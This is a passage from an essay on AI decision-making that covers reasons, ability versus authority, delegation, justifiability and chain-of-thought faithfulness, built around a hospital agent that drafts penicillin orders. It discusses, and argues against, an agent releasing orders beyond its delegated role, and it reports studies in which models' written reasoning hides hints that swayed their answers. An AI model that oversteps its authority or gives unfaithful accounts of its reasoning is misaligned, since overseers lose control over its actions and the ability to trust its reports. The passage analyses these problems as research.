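One criticism is that a reward is a poor substitute for a reason. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, of different kinds. Smoking a cigarette gives pleasure and damages your health, and a single reward for smoking hides both facts. An agent trained on rewards can justify its choice only by saying that it maximised the reward. The reason-based agents do better because they can cite the fact that favoured an action and the rule that had priority. However, Knoks and Slavkovik also report almost universal agreement that reasons come in degrees. A default rule has a rank but no degree of strength,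 so "someone is drowning" counts the same whether the person has ten seconds left or ten minutes. Several lower-ranked reasons also cannot together outweigh a higher-ranked one. Dargasz therefore suggests that future work could use expected outcomes to set priorities.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to a fixed order of importance. The relative importance of two considerations can change with the situation. A child's welfare matters more than a promise when the child is drowning, but a promise to drive a friend to surgery matters more than the child's grazed knee. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who devised the method behind Dargasz's single-score agent, later built agents that follow a fixed order, maximising one value first, then the next. The agents in Dargasz's experiments also have a fixed order, so they would need separate labels for mortal danger and grazed knees, and somebody would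 have to think of these in advance. Horty's fuller version, in which rules can change priorities, is better suited to such cases, but Dargasz describes it without using it.

The agent still can't fully explain its actions. Knoks and Slavkovik separate the question of why an action is right overall from the question of why a given fact is a reason at all. Citing the reasons in the case answers the first question, but the second needs a substantive moral theory, such as one about consequences or respect for persons. The agent can explain that it withheld the penicillin because the patient refused and refusals have priority, but if asked why a refusal counts, it can say only that its judge told it so. This may be enough for routine orders. It won't help the agent with a refusal unlike any its judge has ruled on, such as one that the patient made years ago or that her family reports on her behalf,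 because whether such a refusal counts depends on why refusals count at all.

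## Why being able to act does not justify acting

An agent that weighs every reason correctly may still not be entitled to decide. Suppose the hospital asked its agent only to *draft* penicillin orders for a doctor to check and release, but the agent's login also lets it release them. The patient has tested negative for penicillin allergy and has not refused the drug, and the loss from an allergic reaction is 20 times the benefit of treatment. Releasing the order is then better than holding it, and the agent is able to release it. But the agent lacks *authority*, the held or delegated standing that entitles an agent to make a given kind of decision.

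### What ability is

A simple account treats ability as a kind of possibility. On this account, you are able to do something if you do it in some possible situation where certain facts about you and your surroundings stay the same. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that this can't be right, because two rules that hold for possibility don't hold for ability.

The first rule is that whatever happens is possible. This rule fails for ability, because a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life without having the ability to hit it. In a passage quoted in *Week 1* (Mandelkern 2024), Kenny also says he can't spell "seize", because he only guesses and gets it right half the time.

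The second rule is that if it is possible for one of two things to happen, at least one of them must be possible by itself. Kenny's counterexample is a pack of cards lying face down. On request, you can draw a card that is red or black, but you can't draw a red one, and you can't draw a black one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the simple account is inconsistent with this. In any situation where you draw a card that is red or black, the card is red or the card is black, so the account implies that you are able to draw a red card or able to draw a black one.

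In 1988, Mark Brown proposed a definition that avoids both problems:

- You are able to bring about A if some action open to you would guarantee A, meaning that A is true in every situation that might result.

When you pick a card from 52 lying face down, you have 52 possible actions. Each guarantees a card that is red or black, but none guarantees a red one. Similarly, no throw the hopeless darts player could have made guaranteed a bullseye.

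The situations that might result from an action must include every situation you can't rule out. Suppose someone has already shuffled a pack of cards and the seventeenth card is red. Drawing that card would guarantee a red card, but you still can't draw a red card on request, because you don't know which one to take. Jill, the doctor who couldn't tell the cure from the poison, had the same problem. One of her options would have cured John completely, but she couldn't reliably choose it.

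Brown's definition is too strict for some purposes, since even an expert darts player sometimes misses. Romy Jaster's account requires only that the agent succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to. Denials of ability raise a different difficulty. Suppose you will win if you draw a club. Mandelkern (2024) points out in *Week 2* that it sounds wrong to say "I can't win", even though no action guarantees a club. *Ability and Possibility* argues that statements about ability have two readings, and that accidental success is enough on only one of them.

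The hospital needs both readings. When it relies on the agent to enter the right dose, a lucky guess isn't good enough. But when it says that the agent *can't* release orders, it should mean that the agent has no way to release them, even by accident.

### Seeing to it that something happens

*STIT logic*, whose name is short for "seeing to it that", adds an account of what agents actually do and how their choices combine. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, set out several versions. At each moment, many complete courses of events, called *histories*, are still possible. An agent's options divide these histories into groups, and by choosing an option it restricts the future to one group. The version named after Brian Chellas then says:

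- An agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history that its present choice leaves open.

Under this definition, everyone sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. A "deliberative" version therefore also requires that A was avoidable. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9* explains that without this requirement, one could object that the circumstances left the agent no real choice.

Suppose that releasing a drug requires a request from the agent and a confirmation from a pharmacist:

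| | Pharmacist confirms | Pharmacist refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests release | Released | Not released |
| Agent only drafts | Not released | Not released |

If the agent requests a release, the result still depends on the pharmacist, so the agent doesn't see to it that the drug is released, even if the pharmacist confirms. If the agent only drafts the order, it does see to it that the drug is not released. The agent can therefore prevent a release but can't bring one about alone. The hospital's actual software has no confirmation step, so there the agent can either release the drug alone or prevent its release.

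In STIT logic, an agent is able to bring about whatever it sees to. Kenny's lucky darts player is not a counterexample, because he hit the bull without seeing to it that he did.

STIT logic assumes that agents choose independently, so any combination of their individual choices is possible. Herzig and colleagues show that, as a result, one agent can see to it that *another* agent sees to it that A only if A was already inevitable. The logic therefore can't express one agent's power over another, such as a doctor's power to instruct the hospital's agent. Its basic definitions also don't distinguish an authorised release from an unauthorised one, although Horty has built an account of obligation on them.

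### From "can" to "may"

Ability does limit what an agent ought to do. According to the principle that *ought implies can*, usually credited to Kant, an agent ought to do something only if it can. If the laboratory's database is down, the agent has no obligation to read a result from it. An agent that deletes its own access also can't read the result, but it ought not to have deleted that access. The relevant ability seems to be the stronger kind. You might draw a red card, but it would be unreasonable to demand one and then blame you for drawing a black one.

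"Ought" implies "can", but the converse is clearly false. An agent can release an order or hold it, but it can't do both, so it can't be obliged to do everything it is able to do.

Being able to do something does not mean that you may do it. Software makes the two easy to confuse, because programmers use the word "permission" for whatever a system lets a user do. If ability implied permission, the only forbidden acts would be ones that nobody could perform, and forbidding those would be pointless. The rule against entering a neighbour's house matters because someone who knows the back door is unlocked could go in.

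### Permissions and powers

The word "right" causes similar confusion. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated several relations that people call rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines precisely. Three of them matter here:

- You have a *permission* to do something if you have no duty not to do it. For example, you may pick up a shell on a beach. (Hohfeld's word was "privilege".)
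- You have a *right against interference* if other people have a duty to you not to get in your way.
- You have a *power* if you can change your own or someone else's permissions, duties or other rights. A captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a duty he didn't have before.

An agent can have a permission, a right against interference, or a power without having the others. It may have permission to draft orders but no right against interference, so a nurse who closes the program halfway through does not wrong it. The agent therefore can't infer from its permission to do a task that it may resist being stopped. An agent can also have a power without permission to use it. If a company tells its purchasing manager not to spend more than £10,000 and she signs a contract for £20,000, the contract may still bind the company, because the supplier was entitled to rely on her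 position.

Releasing an order involves a power, because it gives a nurse a duty to administer the drug. Whether the agent has this power depends on the hospital's rules, not on what the software can do. Anyone can shout the captain's order, but that doesn't give the midshipman a duty to obey. If the agent sends a release message without authority, the nurse may reasonably believe she has a duty to give the drug, but she doesn't have the duty that a doctor's release would create.

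### Delegation

The agent could acquire the missing authority by delegation. To *delegate* is to give someone else the authority to take decisions that you are entitled to take. A delegate can't receive more authority than the delegator holds, because the delegate's authority comes entirely from the delegator. Otherwise, people could escape the limits on their own authority. For example, a junior doctor who may not prescribe chemotherapy could "delegate" that decision to the agent and then tell it to order the drug.

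When a hospital board appoints a surgeon, it uses a power to fill posts that carry permission to operate, and that power is part of its authority. The surgeon may then operate although no board member may, but this is only an apparent exception because the board isn't passing on a permission to operate. Similarly, an admiral can relieve a captain of command by using a power over the captain's authority.

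In a chain of delegation, each delegate has at most the permissions that its delegator both holds and grants. Suppose a doctor who may prescribe antibiotics and painkillers asks an AI agent to draft antibiotic orders. The agent passes the job to a second agent with the instruction "handle this patient's orders". The second agent may at most draft antibiotic orders, and only if the first agent was entitled to delegate.

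Technical access often doesn't narrow in the same way, because both agents may run on an account that can release every drug in the hospital. A clerk with no authority over drugs might then get one just by asking an agent for it. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The hospital could guard against it by formally checking each request against the authority of whoever made it.

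In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) formalise the principle that if x is responsible for y's being responsible for an action, then x is also responsible for the action. A doctor who delegates an action therefore remains responsible for it, although the logic doesn't represent the limits of what she may delegate.

### Whether expertise gives authority

So far, the agent's authority has depended on what somebody granted it. The best argument that competence can create authority comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). It rests on his *normal justification thesis*, which is the second premise below. Applied to the hospital, the argument is:

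1. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
2. The normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would follow your own reasons better by accepting their directives as binding than by judging for yourself.
3. The ward's doctors already have reasons to treat infections and avoid allergic reactions, and the agent bases its decisions on these.
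4. The doctors would follow these reasons better by accepting the agent's decisions about penicillin than by making their own.
5. So the agent has authority over them in decisions about penicillin.

Raz adds that a legitimate directive replaces some of your own reasons, so you shouldn't weigh it against them. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that out of 1,000 orders, the agent would decide 980 correctly and the doctors 960. They disagree about 40 orders, and the agent is right about 30 of these. Doctors who always follow the agent get 980 right. If they overrule it in a random half of the disagreements, they get 970 right, and if they overrule it in all of them, they get 960 right. A doctor who could tell when she was right and the agent was wrong should overrule it in those cases, but then the fourth premise wouldn't hold for those cases.

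David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being an expert doesn't make anyone the boss. He was arguing mainly against rule by the wisest, but his point applies more widely. Suppose your neighbour is much better with money than you are. You would do well to take her advice, perhaps all of it. But you do her no wrong by ignoring it, and she has no right to log in to your bank account and move your savings.

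Raz's own limits on the thesis exclude some of these cases. He thinks authority varies with the person and the subject, so an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's authority on the safety of drugs. In a 2006 essay, he also limits authority to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for yourself. That is plausibly not true of accepting medical treatment, in which case even a perfect judge of the patient's interests would have no authority to override her refusal.

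Raz also accepts that reasons against recognising an authority can defeat the case for it. The hospital has such a reason, because if everyone who was the better judge of some question could release drugs, staff wouldn't know whose decision counted, and a patient might receive two drugs that interact. The doctors could then follow their reasons less well overall, even if the agent's individual decisions were better than theirs.

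A defender of Raz could answer that a well-organised hospital would avoid this confusion by announcing that the agent is in charge of penicillin, but that announcement would grant the agent authority. Until someone entitled to grant that authority does so, the agent's better record is a reason to change its instructions but does not permit it to ignore them. An agent that treated its own estimate of its competence as a source of authority would also be authorising itself to act.

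### Why the conditions cannot be averaged

If a designer averages evidence, ability and authority into one score, high scores for the first two can outweigh a lack of authority. In the hospital case, the agent scores 0.98 for evidence, 1 for ability and 0 for authority, for a mean of 0.66. If the rule is to act whenever the mean is at least 0.6, the agent will release the order although nobody authorised it to.

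Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of 0.67 would stop every action the agent has no authority to take, since two perfect scores and a zero have a mean of just under 0.67. But an agent with full ability and authority could then release penicillin when the probability that the patient is not allergic is only 0.01. This drug requires a probability of 0.952, and the threshold would have to be 0.984 to guarantee it. At that level, a high score on one condition can hardly compensate for a low score on another, so there is little point in averaging.

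The clearest problem is the score for ability, because being able to release a drug is not a reason to release it. Without access to the release function, the agent's mean score is 0.33. If a faulty software update gives it access, the mean doubles and passes the threshold of 0.6, even though the patient's condition and the agent's instructions have not changed.

The agent should instead test each condition separately. The evidence is sufficient, because 0.977 is above 0.952, and the agent is able to release the order, but it must not do so because it has no authority. If it isn't sure what its instructions allow, it needs enough evidence for the claim "I am authorised to release this order", and evidence about the allergy doesn't support that claim.

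### Emergencies

Emergencies seem to show that the need for authority can be outweighed. If the man sees smoke coming from his neighbours' house and hears a child inside, he may go in through the unlocked door without anyone's authority. Similarly, if the hospital's patient will die without penicillin, no doctor is answering, and only the agent can release the drug in time, it would be perverse to let her die because the agent was instructed to "draft".

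A rule that always requires prior authorisation is too strict, because necessity can also permit an act. It does so only if the danger is grave and immediate, nobody with authority can act in time, and the act does no more than the danger requires. The test should therefore be whether the agent has either authorisation or a case of necessity that meets these conditions. A large benefit isn't enough. If a doctor will answer within a minute and the delay will do no harm, an agent that isn't authorised to give a drug must wait for her, however badly the patient needs it.

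Necessity also permits the man to do less than authority would. He may enter the house, but he may not sell the furniture or order other neighbours to go in with him. Estlund thinks an emergency can sometimes create authority over other people too. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that she has it anyway, because the passenger would be wrong to withhold his consent. That argument depends on what the passenger owes the injured, so it doesn't imply that experts have authority in ordinary cases.

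An agent that may act on necessity must also judge when necessity applies. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 orders are emergencies of this kind, and the agent recognises all of them but also misclassifies 1% of the other orders as emergencies. It would then override its instructions about 110 times, and about 100 of these would be mistakes. A hospital can reduce this problem by authorising an emergency procedure in advance. For example, it could allow the agent to release a first dose if two doctors have failed to answer for five minutes. The agent would then be using delegated authority and wouldn't need to appeal to necessity.

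### Justification as permission

Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, build authorisation into a formal definition of justification. Their framework is for software agents that belong to different organisations, such as hospitals that share medical data:

justifies(c, a, e) := effect-of(a, e) ∧ permitted(c, a)

A *configuration* c is a snapshot of the system, including the statements agents have made and the agreements in force. A configuration and an action a justify an effect e if the action has that effect and is permitted. Each action carries a set of messages, called its *payload*, which together express a policy. The action is permitted if it meets three conditions:

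- **Valid:** the policy expressed by the payload is valid, which roughly means that it doesn't violate its own rules.
- **Sourced:** every message in the payload is one that its author has actually stated.
- **Based:** the payload includes an agreement in force, which the action names as its basis.

Suppose the hospital's agreement makes a policy invalid if it includes a release that no doctor has authorised. If the agent's payload contains only this agreement and its own statement that it is releasing the order, the release is prohibited. The agent can't invent the doctor's authorisation, because a message she never stated would not be sourced. Once she states it and the agent adds it to the payload, the release is permitted.

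Strong evidence can't compensate for a missing authorisation here, because the definition doesn't mention evidence, which is also its main omission. Messages express what their authors assert, so a doctor's mistaken statement that the patient has no allergy works as well as a true one. The agent also chooses most of the payload, so it could leave out a nurse's statement that the patient once reacted severely to penicillin, unless the agreement requires it to address past reactions. The definition doesn't involve weighing reasons either. If the policy permits both releasing the drug and holding it, either action can be justified, even if one is much worse for the patient.

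Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that new statements can't make a permitted action prohibited as long as its agreement remains in force. This lets auditors check an action years later without having seen every statement made since. But new evidence can still weaken the case for a permitted action. If somebody finds an old note of a severe reaction, the release will still count as permitted, although the claim it relied on has lost much of its support.

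## Acting for a reason and being given one afterwards

An agent in JustAct could decide to release an order and only then look for messages that permit the release. The messages would be genuine and the release would count as permitted, even though the messages played no part in the decision.

An agent can cite good evidence for an action without having acted on that evidence. Suppose two items in a patient's file favour releasing an order for penicillin: her negative skin test, and an admission form on which the software enters "no known allergies" for everyone. One agent, the *test agent*, releases the order because of the test. Another, the *form agent*, releases it because of the form and would have done so whatever the test showed. Both agents can cite the test when a reviewer asks for a justification, and it is an equally good justification in both cases, but only the test agent acted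 on it.

### Having a reason and using it

The *basing relation* is the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, but believes he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. Her belief is true and she has a justification for it, but her belief isn't justified, because she doesn't base it on the evidence. Her case differs from that of Russell's man, who had only a wrong reason for his belief about the Prime Minister's name.

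On *causal* accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it. This definition needs some restriction. Suppose a suspect's confession startles a detective so much that she drops her file, the suspect's photograph falls out, and she decides from his face that he is guilty. The confession caused her belief, but her belief isn't based on it.

Keith Lehrer rejected causal accounts altogether because of a case he published in 1971. A lawyer who trusts tarot cards concludes from a reading that his client is innocent of a murder. He then works out a sound but complicated argument for the same conclusion. The crime stirs such strong feelings that the argument alone would not have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent, because he understands the argument. Critics can reply that he would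 have trusted the cards just as firmly if they had been wrong.

Kant gave the classic example for actions in 1785. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, even children, because a good reputation helps his business. Kant said that the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not *from* duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. The unfairness of cheating a child is a normative reason for his prices, but it isn't what motivates him.

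We care about the shopkeeper's motive partly because we want to know whether he deserves credit. This may not matter for a machine, since nobody needs to decide whether to admire the hospital's agent. But the shopkeeper's motive also helps us predict what he will do. He might well overcharge a tourist who will never come back, and the form agent will release penicillin to the next patient even if her test is positive.

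### Justifying decisions without explaining them

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that AI decisions need normative reasons and not motivating ones. The argument is roughly this:

1. Many of the most capable models are too complex for anyone to find out what moved them to a decision.
2. The popular methods of explaining such a model afterwards don't reveal this either.
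3. Whether a decision is acceptable depends on the normative reasons for it, which people can give without knowing how the model reached it.
4. So we should require decisions to be *justifiable* rather than *explainable*.

They support the second premise with LIME, a widely used explanation method. Suppose a model denies Steve a loan. LIME builds a simple linear model that also denies him the loan, then reports how much weight it gives his income or debts. For another applicant, Stacey, the weights would be different. The simple model resembles the original only near one applicant, just as a tangent stays close to a curve only near the point where they touch.

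For the third premise, they compare the reviewer of an AI decision to an appeal court. In many American appeals, the judges accept the trial court's findings of fact and check its decision for legal errors. They don't investigate whether, for example, a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. Several sound legal arguments may support the same verdict, and the trial judge may not know her own real motives.

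An explanation is also not enough to make a decision acceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

On their account, a decision is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for the expected benefits and harms it distributes. The justification can appeal to the outcomes, the process, or both. Their main example is a queue of 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, while the 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the white patients in positions 1 to 50. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57 and asks why. A list of the model's most influential inputs wouldn't answer his question, because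 he needs a moral argument about considerations such as need, the chance of a successful transplant and the irrelevance of race. His position in this queue seems hard to defend on such grounds.

Babic and colleagues consider the defence that a random draw determined the order. They think a draw would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs, though it might be acceptable for urgent vaccines. But the defence works only if there was a draw. In a random order, the chance that 50 particular patients fill the first 50 places is about 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>, so nobody should believe that a draw took place without a record of it. A justification that appeals to a fair process is partly a claim about how the decision was made.

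They give a similar example, in which a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The disparity may be acceptable if the white patients are sicker, but not if the hospital more often fails to notice when Black patients are ill. Somebody has to find out which happened, but that doesn't require a full account of how the model works.

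### A good reason and a bad cause

A harder test is a decision that has a good justification but a discriminatory cause. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes Herbert, a personnel manager who uses an accredited hiring system. He considers one applicant, April, among the best three, but the system leaves her out. Herbert can't tell whether the system detected that people with her qualifications soon move on to better jobs or whether it is biased against Black women.

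Suppose the pattern about short stays is real, but the system rejected April because she is a Black woman. A reviewer who follows the appeal-court model would uphold the rejection after finding a respectable reason for it. But April has a serious complaint, because the system would have kept a white man with the same record.

In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow an exception for their appeal court, where proof that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. They treat this as an extreme case, but the reasoning behind it extends to others. A bribe matters because the judge would have found an opinion to suit whoever paid her, even though it doesn't make the opinion she wrote any less sound. April can likewise object that the system would have rejected her whether or not the respectable reason applied. If the bribe is relevant, so is April's race, and the review has to consider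 more than the quality of the stated reasons.

One reply is that patterns across many cases reveal such factors without any explanation of the model. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, attributes this argument to Krishnan. Suppose the system assesses 200 Black and 200 white applicants with equally good records, and rejects 140 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white applicants. Each rejection might have a plausible reason, but a gap of 40 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

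This is a strong reply, but a pattern can show that the system discriminates without showing whom it discriminated against. If the bias caused 40 of the 140 rejections, the chance that it caused April's is 29%. Finding a pattern also requires many cases and a record of the relevant factor, so a search for patterns would probably miss a judge who took one bribe.

Herbert can also test a machine in a way that nobody can test a judge, by submitting April's application again with her race and sex changed. If the system now accepts her, her race and sex made the difference. If it still rejects her, it may have inferred her original race and sex from other details, such as the college, hobbies and postcode that Baum, Mantel and colleagues mention. Herbert would need to change those too, and he would know which to change first if he had an accurate explanation of what the system relied on.

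Babic and colleagues are right that people can often find a bad cause of a decision without fully explaining the model. But the cause still matters even when there is a good reason for the decision.

### Whether AI systems have reasons of their own

A further question is whether April's race was the system's *reason* for rejecting her. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why we act from the reasons for which we act. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping explains your absence but isn't a consideration you acted on. It is one if you see a doctor because you keep oversleeping. There are clearly reasons why AI systems behave as they do, but whether they act for reasons is disputed.

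Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that they do, in a loose sense:

1. A motivating reason is a consideration that, in the agent's eyes, counts in favour of what it does, whether or not the agent is right.
2. This doesn't require awareness. It is enough that the information plays a certain role in determining what the agent does.
3. Information plays this role in AI systems, which recommend one candidate over another because of what their data contain.
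4. So AI systems have motivating reasons.

The usual objection is that the real process is too complex to state as a reason. One reply is that the reasons people give for their own actions also simplify something far more complex. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli similarly defends explanations that people can interpret, even if they do not faithfully describe how the network computes its predictions. In a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us.

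Herbert would also learn more from reasons than from some other explanations. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended her without the bribe. The system might have counted the bribe against her, or it might only have disregarded her Yale degree because of it. Herbert could agree with one judgement and not the other, so he needs to know which one the system made.

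Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that neither of the main families of views about such explanations fits AI:

- **Causal or dispositional views** explain an action by states that cause it or dispose the agent towards it. To be motivating reasons, these states must ground a normative attitude, and it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could do so.
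- **Interpretative views** require an explanation to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why it seemed right, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Opaque models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

In *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff argues that current AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life". Graff prefers to call the outputs of explanation methods causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on AI too much. Marchettoni's test in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025) is easier for a machine to pass. The machine has to be able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons.

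Graff disagrees with Baum's group mostly about the second premise. If information only has to play the right role, a thermostat seems to have a motivating reason for turning on the heating. Baum's group could accept this, since they say they use the term loosely. They also needn't think that machines act as people do. One of them, Eva Schmidt, says in *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025) that human action involves "two-way powers" to do something or not, which current AI systems plausibly lack.

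The loose sense is often enough for a reviewer. If April's race determined her rejection, the company has wronged her whether we call her race the system's reason or only a cause. But Graff's warning matters for new cases. A doctor who withholds penicillin because the patient refused it will also recognise a refusal made in a letter or by a shake of the head. We could also say that a system acted on the patient's refusal if it withheld penicillin because the word "refuses" appeared in her notes, but that system may miss a refusal made in a letter.

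### Reliable processes and accessible grounds

The dispute about opaque systems resembles an older one about belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. *Internalists* hold that the believer must have access to the grounds for the belief. Laurence BonJour supports the internalists with the example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. He is right, but from his own point of view his belief is no better than a hunch. Reliabilists can reply that most of us know plenty of facts without remembering how we learned them.

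Durán and Jongsma apply reliabilism to AI. According to Buijsman, they hold that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system even if nobody can explain it. Reliability, for them, requires more than accuracy on a test. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces might score well but would fail their standard, because experts know that facial structure doesn't reliably indicate criminality.

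In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) thinks language models meet the reliabilist standard but not the internalist one. The models reliably pass on information whose grounds other people have established, but do not have those grounds themselves. Hila worries that people who rely on them will stop understanding why their beliefs are true.

Reliabilists need to know what a decision was based on, because that determines which process to assess. Trusting a negative skin test gives the right answer for 97.7% of patients who test negative, while trusting the admission form gives the right answer for 90% of all patients. A drug with a loss of 20 requires 95.2%, so the form agent's belief falls short, although the file contains evidence that would be sufficient. A reviewer who judged the form agent by the test it cites would be assessing the wrong process. Access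 to the grounds isn't enough either, because both agents can read the test report.

A reliable system doesn't guarantee reliable decisions when people make the final choice. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the two disagreed. In Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one. Buijsman suggests giving AI a supporting role, so that people can explain their decisions without referring to the system.

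### Whether written reasoning names what changed the answer

A language model can state its own reasons. Many models now write out a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem before the answer. Suppose the hospital's agent writes "the test is negative, so release the order". Researchers can check whether such a text names what moved the model:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
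2. They ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023, and found that cues in the prompt swayed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered or cut short the reasoning itself, and found that answers depended on it far more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

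*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A panel of three language models and a program that searched for set phrases then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Measurement | Hint acknowledged |
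|---|---|
| Lowest model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Highest model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Hints that appeal to consistency | 35.5% |
| Hints that invite the model to agree with someone (sycophancy) | 53.9% |
| Keyword count, reasoning text | about 87.5% |
| Keyword count, final answer | about 28.6% |

Training method and model family predicted these rates better than size did. The rates also depend on how the texts are classified. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, some classifiers agreed with each other little more than they would by chance.

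Young suggests, based on the gap between the last two rows, that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. That may be too strong, because a final answer is usually shorter than the reasoning, and a keyword can appear in the reasoning without the model admitting that the hint mattered. Still, a reviewer who sees only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgements, so the hospital should keep the reasoning as well.

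Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text which omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything in a large computation, but what it does describe may be accurate. In their main tests of three small models, at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test. But in many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these failed cases, so the text had contributed to the answer. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it. For example, a model might write mostly about the facts that favour the hinted answer.

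They then generated 128 responses to each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, but the other two had a chance below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in a visual mark, generating more responses made little difference.

The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a reader who gets only one response. A 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is compatible with an average chance of only 13% per attempt. If April is told that the system considered her work experience, that may be true but leave out the factor that led to her rejection.

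Written reasoning can still provide some evidence about what caused a model's action. Suppose an irrelevant cue determines 1 in 10 of an agent's releases, and the agent never mentions the cue when it made no difference. If the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the chance that the cue determined the release falls from 10% to 6.3% if the agent acknowledges cues as rarely as the lowest-scoring model in Young's study, and to 1.1% if it acknowledges them as often as the highest-scoring one. Because this rate varies so much between models, the hospital would need to measure it for its own agent, preferably on drug orders rather than exam questions.

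### Trusting the next decision

If a patient's test is negative and nothing else counts against releasing the order, the test justifies the release whichever agent made it. A reviewer can infer much less from this about what the agent will do next. Out of 1,000 patients, the test agent and the form agent make the same decision about the 875 who test negative, so however many of these releases the reviewer checks, the likelihood ratio between the two agents stays at 1. The agents differ only over the 125 patients who test positive. The form agent gives penicillin to all 125, including the 80 who are allergic.

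Babic and colleagues could reply that they trust a model only if it is reliable as well as justifiable. They think we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them, but that machines have no readily discernible motives and are only useful or not useful. A good track record gives grounds for trust only in conditions like those in which the machine earned it. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic where half the patients are allergic. Among 1,000 patients there, the test agent would give penicillin to 100 allergic patients, and the form agent would give it to all 500. To predict this difference, the hospital must know what each agent responds to.

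People often don't know their own motives, so this may seem to hold machines to a higher standard. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) also points out that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in entirely human science. But *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. One difference is that a person who gives a reason in public may feel bound by it and act on it next time, even if it wasn't her original motive. When a program writes a justification for a decision another program has already made, this doesn't change how the second program will act. The reason-based agents described earlier avoid this problem because the rules they cite are the ones that restricted their choice.

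The hospital can run its own version of the hint test on other agents. It can take a record that led to a release, change the skin test from negative to positive, and resubmit it in a simulation. If the agent still releases the order and cites the form, its decision did not depend on the negative test.

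## Answering to others for an action

Suppose the hospital runs this check and discovers that its agent has been releasing penicillin because of the admission form. The discovery protects nobody unless someone has to respond to it. *Accountability* is the relation that creates this duty. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*:

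- The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
- The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
- The actor may face consequences.

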